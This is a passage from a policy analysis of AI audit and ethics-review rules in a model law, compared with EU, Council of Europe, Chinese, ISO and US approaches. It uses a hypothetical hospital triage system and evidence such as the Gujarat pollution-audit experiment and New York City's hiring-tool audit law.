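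Patients are worse off than the company if the conclusion is favourable, because these clauses give them no way to contest it. The woman with the heart attack could use article 24.4 to request an independent legal review of the public hospital's system, but a patient at a private clinic couldn't.

### Lawful, but illegitimate

Article 16.5 requires a check against the ethical principles in "Article 18 of this Code", but article 18 deals with legal liability, so the reference is almost certainly a numbering error. The best substitute is article 17.1, which lists dignity, autonomy, physical and mental integrity, justice, equality, non-discrimination, solidarity, privacy, environmental responsibility and duties to future generations, but doesn't rank them. Non-discrimination supports lowering the score for women, while physical integrity could be a reason for or against it, because the change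 protects some patients and delays others.

Article 17.1 also declares that a system that fails ethical standards can't be legitimate, even if it formally meets the technical and legal criteria. This is sensible because laws lag behind technology, and a company can satisfy every written rule while harming people in a way no legislator foresaw. The blood pressure rule in the triage system, for example, probably broke no law.

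But if the model law itself makes ethical standards compulsory, a system that violates them also violates the law, and article 17.1 adds nothing. If the article does add something, it lets the regulator ban a product that complies with every rule its developer could have read. That would conflict with article 24.1, which requires clear and transparent rules for AI and presumes that people act lawfully until someone proves otherwise. The most reasonable reading is that "legal criteria" means other legislation, such as medical device law. A medical certificate then wouldn't protect the triage company from an ethical objection, but the objection would still have to rest on a principle in the model law.

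The rules for courts come closer to a measurable standard. Article 30.2 requires several fairness metrics, including equal error rates between groups and calibration by group. For a simple label such as "urgent", calibration means that the label is right equally often in each group. A system usually can't achieve both. If p is the share of a group that is urgent, r the share of urgent patients the system finds, and f the share of other patients it wrongly marks as urgent, then the share of "urgent" labels that are right is:

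p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose the system finds 70% of urgent patients and wrongly marks 2% of the others as urgent, in every age group. Among patients over 70, 10% are urgent, and an "urgent" label is right 80% of the time. Among younger patients, only 2% are urgent, and the label is right 42% of the time. The company could make the label equally reliable for both groups only by making the error rates unequal, unless the system raised no false alarms.

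Article 30.2 sets no thresholds and doesn't rank the metrics, yet signs of discriminatory influence are grounds for immediate suspension. A lawyer who wanted to exclude a court's AI tool could almost always find a metric it failed. The certifying body would have to choose the most important metric for each use in advance and explain the choice.

### Assessing rights in the EU

The nearest equivalent in the EU AI Act is the fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27 requires one from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and operators of certain systems for credit scoring and insurance. The public hospital would have to complete the assessment before it first used the triage system. In it, the hospital would describe how and how often it planned to use the system, who might be affected, what harm they might suffer, how staff would oversee the system, and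 what the hospital would do if something went wrong.

The duty applies from 2 December 2027. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office published a draft questionnaire in November 2026, prepared with input from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the Office is looking for operators to test the draft on their own systems. Operators will have to use the final version and send the results to the market surveillance authority.

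Under article 27, the operator assesses itself and the authority receives the results, but the article doesn't require the authority's approval to use the system. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 96*, which explains the article's purpose, suggests that operators could involve people affected by the system where appropriate. Kostenko makes outside experts compulsory for high-risk systems. This is an advantage for patients, because a hospital that has already paid for a system may be reluctant to find fault with it.

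The EU rule handles repetition better, though. In the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduce, an operator may in similar cases rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the developer, but must update the information when something changes. Forty hospitals could therefore share much of the work, but not all of it, because a hospital with one nurse on duty at night faces a different risk from one with six.

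Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, explains how such an assessment can be done alongside an ethics review. The note is advice for researchers applying for EU funding, not official guidance. It distinguishes whether a system fits the values of the communities where people will use it from whether it respects the rights of the individuals it affects. One of its examples is personalised medicine, where a system that under-represents some groups may harm both their right to health and their right to equal treatment. The distinction would help Kostenko's commissions separate matters a community can reasonably debate, such as how much it values speed over privacy, from rights it can't remove by vote, such as a woman's right to equal care.

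The method grades likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that it uses no numerical scores and doesn't average across rights. If an assessor scored the triage system's risks from 1 to 4 and gave it 1 for privacy, 1 for freedom of expression and 4 for non-discrimination, the average would be 2. That sounds acceptable, but it would hide the risk to women with chest pain, just as the 97% accuracy did.

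### HUDERIA and China's ethics committees

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has its own method, HUDERIA, which its committee on AI adopted in November 2024 as non-binding guidance. Assessors use it to examine effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law in four parts: an analysis of the context, consultation with the people affected, an assessment of risks and impacts, and a plan to reduce them. They consider how serious and how likely a harm is, how many people it affects and whether it is reversible.

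At the hospital, two delays of the same length would count very differently if only one caused irreversible harm. An extra hour's wait costs a patient with a sprained ankle only time, while a patient with a heart attack may lose heart muscle that never recovers. HUDERIA also makes consultation a separate part of the work, so the assessors would be likely to hear from women whom a doctor had once sent home with a diagnosis of "anxiety".

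China's system grew out of research ethics. Under trial measures that took effect in December 2023, organisations that do ethically sensitive research in AI, medicine or the life sciences must set up their own ethics committees. Each committee needs at least seven members, including some from outside the organisation. It reviews a project before it starts, can refuse approval, and normally reviews the project again at least once a year. A researcher who disagrees with a decision can appeal to that same committee.

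For some projects, outside experts must also review the committee's decision, including for highly autonomous decision systems used where there are risks to safety or health. The triage company could argue that its system isn't highly autonomous, but this argument would be weak if nurses never reorder the queue. In August 2025, the industry ministry and other agencies published draft measures specifically for AI, which also relied on in-house committees and expert review.

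The Chinese measures give an ethics committee a clearer veto than Kostenko does, but that veto applies to research and development. A hospital that only bought a finished system would be much less central to the measures than to article 27.

### What happens when organisations try it

There is little evidence about how ethics-based audits work in practice. The best-known case is the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) observed the company's internal activities for twelve months while it prepared for and underwent such an audit.

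Earlier research focused on metrics and tools for evaluating models. At AstraZeneca, the main difficulties were ones common in large organisations. The company had to apply the same standards across decentralised units, decide what the audit should cover, communicate changes to staff, and measure whether anything had improved.

The study followed one company that had chosen to be audited, with no comparison group, so it can show where an audit gets stuck but not whether the audit made anyone safer. A company forced to undergo an audit may also cooperate much less. Still, the findings raise concerns about Kostenko's proposal, because the model law leaves the scope of the commissions' work vague, and 41 commissions would have great trouble applying the same standard to one triage system.

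*Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms* (Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe, 2025) describes the framework that the Dutch Court of Audit has used on the government's AI systems. The framework covers governance, models and data, privacy, general IT controls and ethics. Its ethical questions concern human autonomy, fairness, prevention of harm, and transparency, and it links them to the other four areas. An auditor who examines the training data therefore also asks whether the data are fair to women.

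This avoids a separate panel and keeps the ethical questions close to the evidence, but auditors may skip questions that don't fit an existing heading. Brand and colleagues criticise the framework for not dealing with AI's effects on human rights in general, and think bias and fairness should have their own area.

### Vague values, unelected judges and ticked boxes

Critics can fairly object that ethical standards are too vague to enforce. As Brand and colleagues point out, even "transparency" can mean either giving users documents or explaining the system's logic. Mökander and colleagues accept that values also conflict. For example, collecting more personal data can make face recognition less biased against some racial groups, but it reduces privacy. They reply that an audit can expose hidden choices so that policymakers can deal with them.

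That reply is convincing for an examination that ends in advice, but much less so for one that can take a product off the market, because developers need to know the rule in advance. The National Code of Ethics that article 16.3 calls for could help if it contained worked cases, such as how much longer one group of patients may wait than another. Until that code is written, the regulator would be safer using ethical conclusions to impose conditions rather than bans.

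Another objection is that nobody elected the people who make these judgements. The model law makes this worse by allowing ethics councils to take over updating some regulations (article 4.5) and to decide what undefined terms mean (article 3.2). A council could therefore write a standard, interpret it and then apply it to the triage company.

High-risk systems already involve value judgements before an ethics council reviews them. An engineer makes one, for example, by deciding that a system should be penalised equally when a heart attack patient is seen too late and when a sprained ankle patient is seen too early. Neither the engineer nor the council is elected, but the council at least has to make its judgement openly. This justifies having the council examine the engineer's choice, but not giving it the final decision. Parliament should set the standard, and an official who answers to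 parliament should consider the council's conclusion and decide whether to withdraw a system.

The objection about box-ticking is harder to answer. A company can hire agreeable experts, hold a meeting and get their approval. The rule in article 18.2 on liability for sham audits doesn't mention ethics commissions. Brand and colleagues want auditors not to treat the audit as an after-the-fact formality, and suggest developers use the audit criteria as a guide from the design stage. Engineers at the triage company might then have tested the system on chest symptoms in women before choosing how to penalise mistakes.

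Requiring answers that somebody can check would help more than good intentions at the design stage, which won't stop a company that only wants the certificate. The law could require the triage commission to name the group of patients that waits longest relative to its medical need, state how much longer that group waits, and list the alternatives the commission rejected. An auditor with the hospital's log could test the first two answers in an afternoon.

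## Who may act as an external auditor, and what keeps the auditor independent?

An auditor who knows where to look could soon find out from the hospital's log which patients wait too long, but she must also be willing to report it. The model law's rules on auditors cover accreditation, independence and liability, but largely omit money.

### What the model law requires of an auditor

In the introduction, Kostenko proposes a national expert council that would accredit auditors, write standards and manage conflicts of interest. But under the opening text of chapter 9, the government approves the accreditation procedures. The government could approve a procedure and leave the council to apply it, but Kostenko does not specify how the two bodies are related.

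The model law also leaves unclear who needs accreditation. Under article 15.3, the supervisory authorities work with independent experts, technical auditors, academics, ethics institutions and public organisations "that have passed state accreditation". If that phrase covers only the public organisations, a technical auditor needs no accreditation. Article 13.4 provides for publicly funded training and certification for experts but doesn't list what they must know, so a specialist in face recognition might qualify to audit the triage system without knowing that a heart attack can look like anxiety.

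Article 18.4 requires only organisational and functional independence. The auditor can't be part of the triage company or take its orders, but she could earn 80% of her income from it, because the article doesn't mention financial independence.

The opening text of chapter 18 extends the auditor's liability under article 18.2 to biased and selective audits. Article 22.1, however, divides liability for damage among the developer, the supplier, the operator and the owner of the data, but not the auditor. To sue the auditor, the woman with the heart attack would have to rely on article 18.2. She would probably have to prove that the audit was careless, that a careful one would have found the fault and, hardest of all, that somebody would have fixed it before the night she came in.

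Article 22.2 provides a simpler check on auditors by creating a largely public register of the organisations responsible for AI systems. The register includes audit results, their dates and the bodies that carried out the audits. Anyone could use it to see whether a firm had audited many systems and passed them all.

Article 6.4 appears to give auditors the power to stop or change a large generative system, but the opening text of chapter 6 only lets them "request" blocking or modification. If article 6.4 prevails, an auditor could threaten to stop a product worth millions and offer to reconsider for a fee, and the article provides no appeal. It would be safer to let the auditor recommend a shutdown and require the regulator to decide within a few days.

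### The audited company as the customer

The chapters on accountability, supervision, legal responsibility and transparency contain no rule on who chooses the external auditor, who pays, or how long an auditor may serve. Article 15.2 obliges whoever is responsible for a system to "conduct" external audits, which suggests the triage company and the hospital would each hire their own auditor. Article 8.3 protects data at the auditors' interface, and article 18.4 limits the publication of audit results to protect secrets. Neither covers the auditor's own duties, such as whether she may work for a rival company the following year.

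Suppose the triage company pays its auditor €50,000 a year and would normally keep her for ten years. If her first report states that the system finds only 40% of urgent cases among women, it would benefit patients, who don't pay her, but the company may replace her, and she would then lose €450,000 in future fees. If she instead tests fewer women and reports that the sample was too small for a firm conclusion, she keeps the client.

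Honest auditors don't fully solve the problem, because the company can choose among them. Suppose half of all competent auditors would fail the triage system because they compare results for men and women, and the other half would pass it because they look at overall accuracy. An auditor drawn at random would pass it half the time. If the company first asks five auditors about their methods, the chance that at least one of them would pass it is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, and the company can hire that one.

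### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required highly polluting factories to have an audit every year. The factories in the experiment hired and paid private auditors. These auditors were supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in waste water and chimney smoke, and report to both the factory and the regulator.

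The scheme already had safeguards that a legislature might well copy for AI. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 factories a year. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

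The experiment covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
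- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the "back-checks".
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges check factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke. The colleges put the figure at 59%.

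| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings in the same range, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: how far auditors overstated the share of readings within the limit | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still placed far too many particulate readings just below the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the factories under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

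About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for those far above the limit. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A few factories under the old system had extremely high readings, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

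Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers didn't randomise that step separately. The changes also didn't make factories more likely to comply with the audit requirement. Roughly three in ten filed no report in a given year under either system, although the penalty could be closure.

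### How much of this would work for AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, but the conflict of interest also exists outside factories. They cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the one paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

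The biggest difference is that a factory inspector measures a known substance against a fixed limit. If an auditor and a back-checker disagree widely about the dust in a chimney, one of them has probably made a mistake or lied. Fairness has no such limit, so back-checks would work best for narrow measurements, such as the share of women's urgent cases that the system finds.

They could work even better for those measurements than in Gujarat, because a second team can run the stored version of the triage system on the same 300 test patients. Smoke varies from day to day, so a repeat measurement of it can differ even when the first was accurate.

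The 20% rate might be too low for AI, though. If a regulator checks one report in five at random, it has an 89% chance of checking at least one of ten false reports from the same auditor. If an AI auditor does only two large audits a year and falsifies both, the chance is 36%. To raise that to 89%, the regulator would have to check about two thirds of all reports. It could do this cheaply by repeating a few tests from each audit instead of occasionally repeating a whole audit.

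Paying auditors for accuracy is riskier. An auditor who earns a bonus when her numbers match a second team's has a reason to concentrate on work that produces clear numbers. She might skip the interview in which an engineer would have mentioned 400 deleted patient records. The bonus should therefore depend only on the measurements, and the contract should require a minimum amount of other work, such as interviews.

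Random assignment seems the most useful part for AI because it also stops a company from choosing the most convenient of several honest auditors with different methods. The regulator would draw only from auditors who understand medical software and have no recent ties to the company. Even if the draw had only three names, the company could no longer choose among them.

Rotating auditors looks like a much weaker safeguard. Gujarat's three-year limit failed to prevent false reports, probably because the next auditor wanted the factory's money just as much. Rotation might still help against friendships that build up over years. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making it compulsory when the US Congress reformed company auditing in 2002, according to Duflo and colleagues, but the final law didn't include it. For AI, rotation also means that more people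 learn the company's secrets and that each new auditor has to spend weeks understanding the system.

A legislature that copied the package would also need a regulator that acts on the reports. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the factories at least once, so factory owners there had good reason to fear an accurate report.

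### The standard for bodies that certify AI management

The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), covers one kind of AI auditor, the bodies that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001. A "management system" here means the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to develop or run AI. The triage company could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate because it assigns responsibilities and reviews risks properly, while its product still ranks women with chest pain too low.

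ISO/IEC's final draft of January 2025 has stricter rules on conflicts of interest than the model law, though the published wording may differ. It bars a certification body from advising its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and from carrying out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". The body may teach public courses and point out weaknesses during an audit, but it can't recommend a specific solution. An auditor could therefore tell the triage company that its tests include too few women, but couldn't sell it a better test set.

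These rules stop auditors from checking their own advice. They don't remove the conflict found in Gujarat, because the draft still treats the organisation under audit as the certification body's client. The triage company could leave a strict certifier for another.

One person may not know everything an AI audit involves, so the draft requires the certification body to assemble a team that understands AI, the relevant law, the client's business and the particular technology. For the triage company, the team would need expertise in healthcare and language processing. This requirement is more useful than Kostenko's "certified experts" because the certifier must match the team to the client.

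The draft also requires insurance or an equivalent, with cover proportional to the clients' turnover. Kostenko's liability rule needs something similar. If thirty patients each won €200,000 from a small audit firm, the firm would owe €6 million and would probably go bankrupt long before paying them all. But the draft's insurance rule wouldn't necessarily help those patients, because it concerns failures in an organisation's management duties and expressly excludes product liability.

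Insurance has another advantage, because an insurer that expects to pay for careless audits may check how its clients work. But heavy liability might lead auditors to avoid hospitals, or to fill their reports with so many reservations that nobody could rely on them.

### Where the auditors would come from

Under chapter 22 of the model law, the triage company and its forty hospitals need 41 external audits a year. If each audit takes two people three weeks, the total is 246 person-weeks, which would keep between five and six auditors working full-time on a single product. A country with 200 similar products would need more than 1,100 auditors.

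Three weeks isn't an extravagant assumption. METR's team at Anthropic spent about 28 person-weeks on a single question.

The law could reduce the work by separating the audit of the product from the audit of its use. One team could spend six person-weeks on the triage system itself, and a single auditor could then spend three days at each hospital checking the logs, the staffing and the nurses' overrides. That would take 30 person-weeks instead of 246. A mistake in the shared product audit would affect every hospital, which is a good reason to use some of the time saved for a back-check.

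The EU has had trouble preparing for a less demanding system, in which many developers assess themselves. In the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, the EU acknowledges that delays in setting up national governance and conformity assessment frameworks made compliance more burdensome than expected. A country that adopted Kostenko's text would need its accreditation system ready before the duty to hire auditors took effect. Otherwise, companies would either break the law or hire whoever was available.

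### State bills on audits in the United States

Some American legislators have proposed compulsory audits for frontier developers without proposing a licensing system for the auditors. *AI Audits*, a policy memo from September 2025, compares bills in four states.

| Bill | Position on outside audits in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Illinois HB 3506 | Proposed at least one a year, by a "reputable" third party |
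| Michigan HB 4668 | Proposed at least one a year from January 2026, by a team with expertise in corporate compliance and in the safety of foundation models |
| California SB 53 | Dropped an earlier plan for yearly audits from 2030 |
| New York RAISE Act | Dropped an earlier plan for yearly audits |

The Illinois and Michigan bills would have the auditor check whether a developer followed its own safety protocol and report any passage too vague to check. Without the second task, a developer could avoid bad findings by promising very little. The developer would have to give the auditor all reasonably necessary material and publish the report within 90 days. It could redact parts if it explained why, but the state's attorney general could see the full version. Violating these duties could cost up to $1 million.

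Both bills leave the choice of auditor to the developer. "Reputable" is a weak test in a new field because few firms have had time to earn a reputation. Michigan's list of skills is a better test. Neither requirement would stop a developer from replacing an auditor who wrote a harsh report, although the duty to publish would let outsiders compare the reports.

In 2025, California and New York enacted laws that rely on published safety protocols, testing records and reports of serious incidents instead of audits. According to *AI Audits*, legislators removed the audit requirements to help the bills pass. The memo says such rules are easier to implement and pose less risk to trade secrets, but that they don't require an outsider to confirm in advance that a developer follows its protocol.

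The memo also describes a compromise, in which a regulator could order an outside evaluation after a major increase in a model's capabilities, a safety incident or evidence that nobody can repeat the developer's tests. This would need fewer auditors than requiring an evaluation every year. But the evaluation would often start only after something had gone wrong, and the regulator would have to notice the event that justified it.

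### Licences, open competition or public inspectors

A licence can keep out people who don't understand the systems they audit. It also gives a firm more reason to turn down a bribe or a generous client if the firm could never work again after a false report. But Gujarat's auditors had certificates too, and hardly anyone checked their work. Higher fees probably wouldn't help much without checks either. Duflo and colleagues cite research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

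Licensing also has drawbacks. It reduces the supply of auditors when there are already too few, and established firms may lobby for conditions that keep out newcomers. It could also lock in audit methods too early. Researchers haven't yet settled how to measure some of the most serious risks of advanced models, so a licensing exam written this year might later test auditors on techniques that no longer work.

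Open competition lets new audit firms try better methods without asking permission, and it lets customers drop bad firms. This works only if the customer wants an accurate report. In Gujarat, the factories wanted a cheap document that satisfied the regulator, so competition pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing one properly.

The market for audits could change if the buyers of AI systems hired the auditors. If an audit of the triage system cost €80,000, forty hospitals could split the cost at €2,000 each. Before buying the system, they would want to know whether it misses heart attacks, since their patients would suffer and their lawyers would have to answer the complaints. After the purchase, a hospital might be less keen to learn that it had chosen badly, so audits commissioned jointly by buyers would work best before a contract is signed or renewed.

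Public inspectors can legally demand files, and a company can't dismiss them for being strict. Sending the most sensitive material only to a small official team also makes security easier to manage. But Gujarat introduced private audits because official inspections, by a regulator responsible for about 20,000 plants, didn't seem to enforce the pollution limits. Governments may also struggle to match the salaries that AI companies pay. When the audited hospital belongs to the state, the inspector and the hospital may answer to the same minister.

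For triage systems and others like them, a mixture looks better than any of the three alone. The regulator would accredit any firm that proved its competence in the relevant field and carried insurance, then pick the auditor at random from the accredited firms. The developer would pay a fixed fee into a public fund, so it couldn't bargain over the price or withhold payment after a bad report. A small public team would repeat some of the tests and publish how often it reproduced each firm's results. Article 8.6 of the model law could provide a basis for that team, because it already requires the regulator to audit "verification procedures in key sectors".

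A random draw would be harder for frontier models, where the regulator might find only three or four capable teams. Some of those teams may rely on the developers they audit for model access in their other research, and they could lose that access after a harsh report even if the developer had no say over their fee. Public testers would have to do more of this work, and the law should guarantee their access so that it doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill.

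## What follows an audit, and do compulsory audits change conduct?

Even if the triage company can't dismiss its auditor, her report won't shorten any patient's wait until somebody acts on it. She might report that the system finds 40% of urgent cases among women and 73% among men, and that a fixed rule moves patients without a blood pressure reading down the queue.

### Stopping the system and repairing it

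Under article 15.4 of the model law, the hospital has to act first. An operator that detects a new and unforeseen risk, an anomaly or a significant deviation from the system's declared characteristics must immediately suspend the affected part or the whole system. It must also start a technical and ethical review, notify the authorities and make sure the incident goes into a state register. Kostenko treats failure to do this as a gross violation, which brings administrative liability and, if the damage is significant, criminal liability.

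If the company's risk map lists vague chest symptoms in women as a known weakness, the hospital can argue that the risk isn't "unforeseen" and keep the system running. Customers of a company that never looked for the weakness would then have a stricter duty than customers of one that documented it honestly. It would be better to tie the duty to how much harm the fault can do.

The option of a partial suspension is useful because the hospital could switch off the blood pressure rule the same afternoon and keep the rest of the ranking. Switching off everything would leave nurses to rank patients by hand on a busy night. But the duty covers only this hospital. The other 39 hospitals would hear about the fault only if the regulator passes the warning on or if they count as "stakeholders", whom the operator must inform when the threat is high.

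If the hospital does nothing, the regulator can suspend the system, revoke its certificate, impose a fine or open a public investigation under article 15.3. Article 14.6 requires a suspension or ban to identify the risks and set a deadline for correcting the violation. When lives are at risk, the ban takes effect at once and is reviewed afterwards. For ethical violations, article 17.4 lets the regulator order the removal of a function even if it works well technically, but the regulator must then consult the public on how to restore compliance. Consultation makes sense for redesigning a welfare system, but it could only cause delay when the fix is to delete a rule, which an engineer can do in ten minutes.

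Under Article 15.4, a suspended system can return to use only with an updated certificate or a favourable official opinion, but the article doesn't require anyone to repeat the test that exposed the fault. Repeating the test on the same patients wouldn't be enough, because the company could adjust the system to pass it and the system could still miss similar patients. A proper retest would therefore use both the original cases and new ones the company hasn't seen.

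### Liability for the fault, the audit and the missing log

When someone breaches the accountability rules, article 13.3 makes whoever controls the system liable whatever the source of the error, expressly including imperfect training. In medicine, significant damage makes the liability "aggravated", and the operator or owner must take public steps to compensate for the damage and prevent a repeat. A hospital might therefore have to pay for a fault built in by the company that made the system. If both were at fault, the hospital could reclaim part of the money from the company under article 22.1.

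The opening text of chapter 18 imposes administrative liability for an improper audit and for failing to preserve logs. Article 18.3, which sets out the types of liability, lists neither, though both probably count as breaches of "regulatory requirements". The chapter sets no amounts, which matters most for logs. If a complete log would cost a hospital €200,000 in a patient's lawsuit and the fine for failing to preserve it is €5,000, a dishonest manager would delete it. The fine should exceed what the hospital could save, or the court should presume that the missing entries supported the patient.

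### Four registers for one result

Articles 13.2 and 15.2 require publication of audit results only if the system has a "socially significant impact", which a triage system surely has. Other clauses require the same results to be entered in several public registers.

| Register | Clause | What it takes from an audit |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI systems | 13.4 | Results of independent audits |
| Audits and certification opinions | 15.5 | Audits of high-risk and "medium-risk" systems |
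| Algorithm transparency | 19.9 | Results of ethical audits, social testing and legal assessments |
| Responsible subjects | 22.2 | Results of accountability and ethics audits, with dates and auditors |

Chapter 5 has no medium-risk class, so it is unclear which systems besides high-risk ones belong in the second register. A bigger problem is keeping four entries consistent. If the triage system failed in June and passed in October, a buyer who checked an outdated register would reject a repaired product. If it passed first and then failed, a buyer could choose a faulty product and put patients at risk. One register with links to the full reports would be cheaper and safer.

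Article 22.3 adds a register of violators, and an entry can temporarily bar a company from public tenders. For a company that sells mainly to public hospitals, this could hurt far more than a fine. The article doesn't specify how long an entry lasts or how a company can have its entry removed after repairing its product.

The most promising idea is the "National Bank of Typical Failures and Anomalies" in article 15.5, which developers could use for training and testing. After reading an entry on the blood pressure rule, another company could find a similar rule in its own product before anyone audited it.

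### Results that nobody may hide

Article 26.2 forbids anyone to hide the results of an ethical examination or restrict public access to them. Article 18.4 requires disclosure of audit results but exempts state, commercial and personal secrets. Because the audit in article 18.4 covers "ethical safety", one finding can fall under both rules. The triage company would call the 40% figure a commercial secret, and a patients' group would reply that it is the result of an ethical examination.

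The two rules can work together if article 26.2 covers the conclusion and article 18.4 covers the evidence behind it. The public would then learn that the system misses 60% of urgent cases among women, and the company could keep its training method secret. Patients' names would stay secret either way. But this reading gives the company a reason to put its worst findings in the technical annex and keep the ethical conclusion short. A legislature should list the facts that are always public, starting with error rates for each group and the conditions under which the system may operate.

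State secrets are harder to handle because the authority that runs a system may also decide what is secret. An independent judge or a parliamentary committee should at least be able to read the full audit report.

### When the public asks for a review

Article 24.4 gives people outside the hospital several ways to start a review of a public-sector system. They can complain to the national human rights or digital rights body, challenge the decision to use the system before an authority or a court, request information, ask members of parliament to hold hearings, or turn to a public or expert institution. The state must provide the review on "accessible terms", which presumably rules out high fees.

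Anyone who asks for a review needs a reasonable suspicion. The woman with the heart attack knows only that she waited three hours. A journalist who could read the error rates in a register would have a much stronger case, so keeping audit results secret would also weaken the right to ask for a review.

Requests for information under article 24.4 can cover technical documentation, while article 19.5 gives victims only what they need to protect their rights. Under a literal reading, a journalist could obtain more of the file than the injured patient could. The article also sets no deadline for a review and doesn't require the hospital to act on the result.

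### New York City's audits of hiring tools

No country has tried Kostenko's rules, but New York City and the EU have made audits of automated systems compulsory. Evidence from these places could show that audits took place, that auditors found real faults, or that somebody changed a system as a result. In the hospital example, the first would mean that a report exists, the second that it includes the 40% figure, and the third that women are treated sooner. The Gujarat experiment with pollution audits covered all three kinds of evidence.

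New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using it. Employers can be fined up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

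The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 1,000 women, the rates are 20% and 12%, and the ratio for women is 0.6. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but not to fix the tool or stop using it, so an employer could comply with the law for years without changing anything. Other discrimination laws still apply.

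Auditors also have a lot of freedom. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules leave open how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer can leave some periods out of the historical data as long as it discloses this.

*Null Compliance* by Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) is the best-known early study of compliance. Its 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (under 5%) and notices to candidates from 13. The 373 employers for which they found no audit report weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs because a recruiter had enough say in the decision. Employers make that judgement themselves, so an outsider can't tell a violation from an exemption, a situation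 the paper calls "null compliance".

Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a ratio of 0.6 also had a good reason to conclude that the law didn't apply to it. At least 116 audits were public by early November 2024, but nobody could calculate the share of employers that complied without a list of those required to publish one.

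The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The December 2025 report called the enforcement "ineffective", partly because the city handled complaints poorly and reviewed compliance inaccurately (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). Among 32 companies, the city's consumer and worker protection agency had found one case of non-compliance, and the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases that the agency had missed (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026).

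If all 17 are real, the agency missed 17 of 18 violations. The 17 are instances, not companies, so the figures don't mean that half the employers broke the law. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

All this evidence is about whether employers had audits and published them. It doesn't show how often the auditors missed a biased tool, or whether any employer dropped or repaired one. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Illinois's human rights law is more direct. Since January 2026, it has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), so an employer there can't comply just by publishing a bad result.

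### Yearly audits of the largest online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms, including the recommender systems that choose what each user sees. Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit of every platform and search engine that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditor checks whether the company meets its main duties under the Act, such as assessing risks to society, handling complaints and disclosing advertising.

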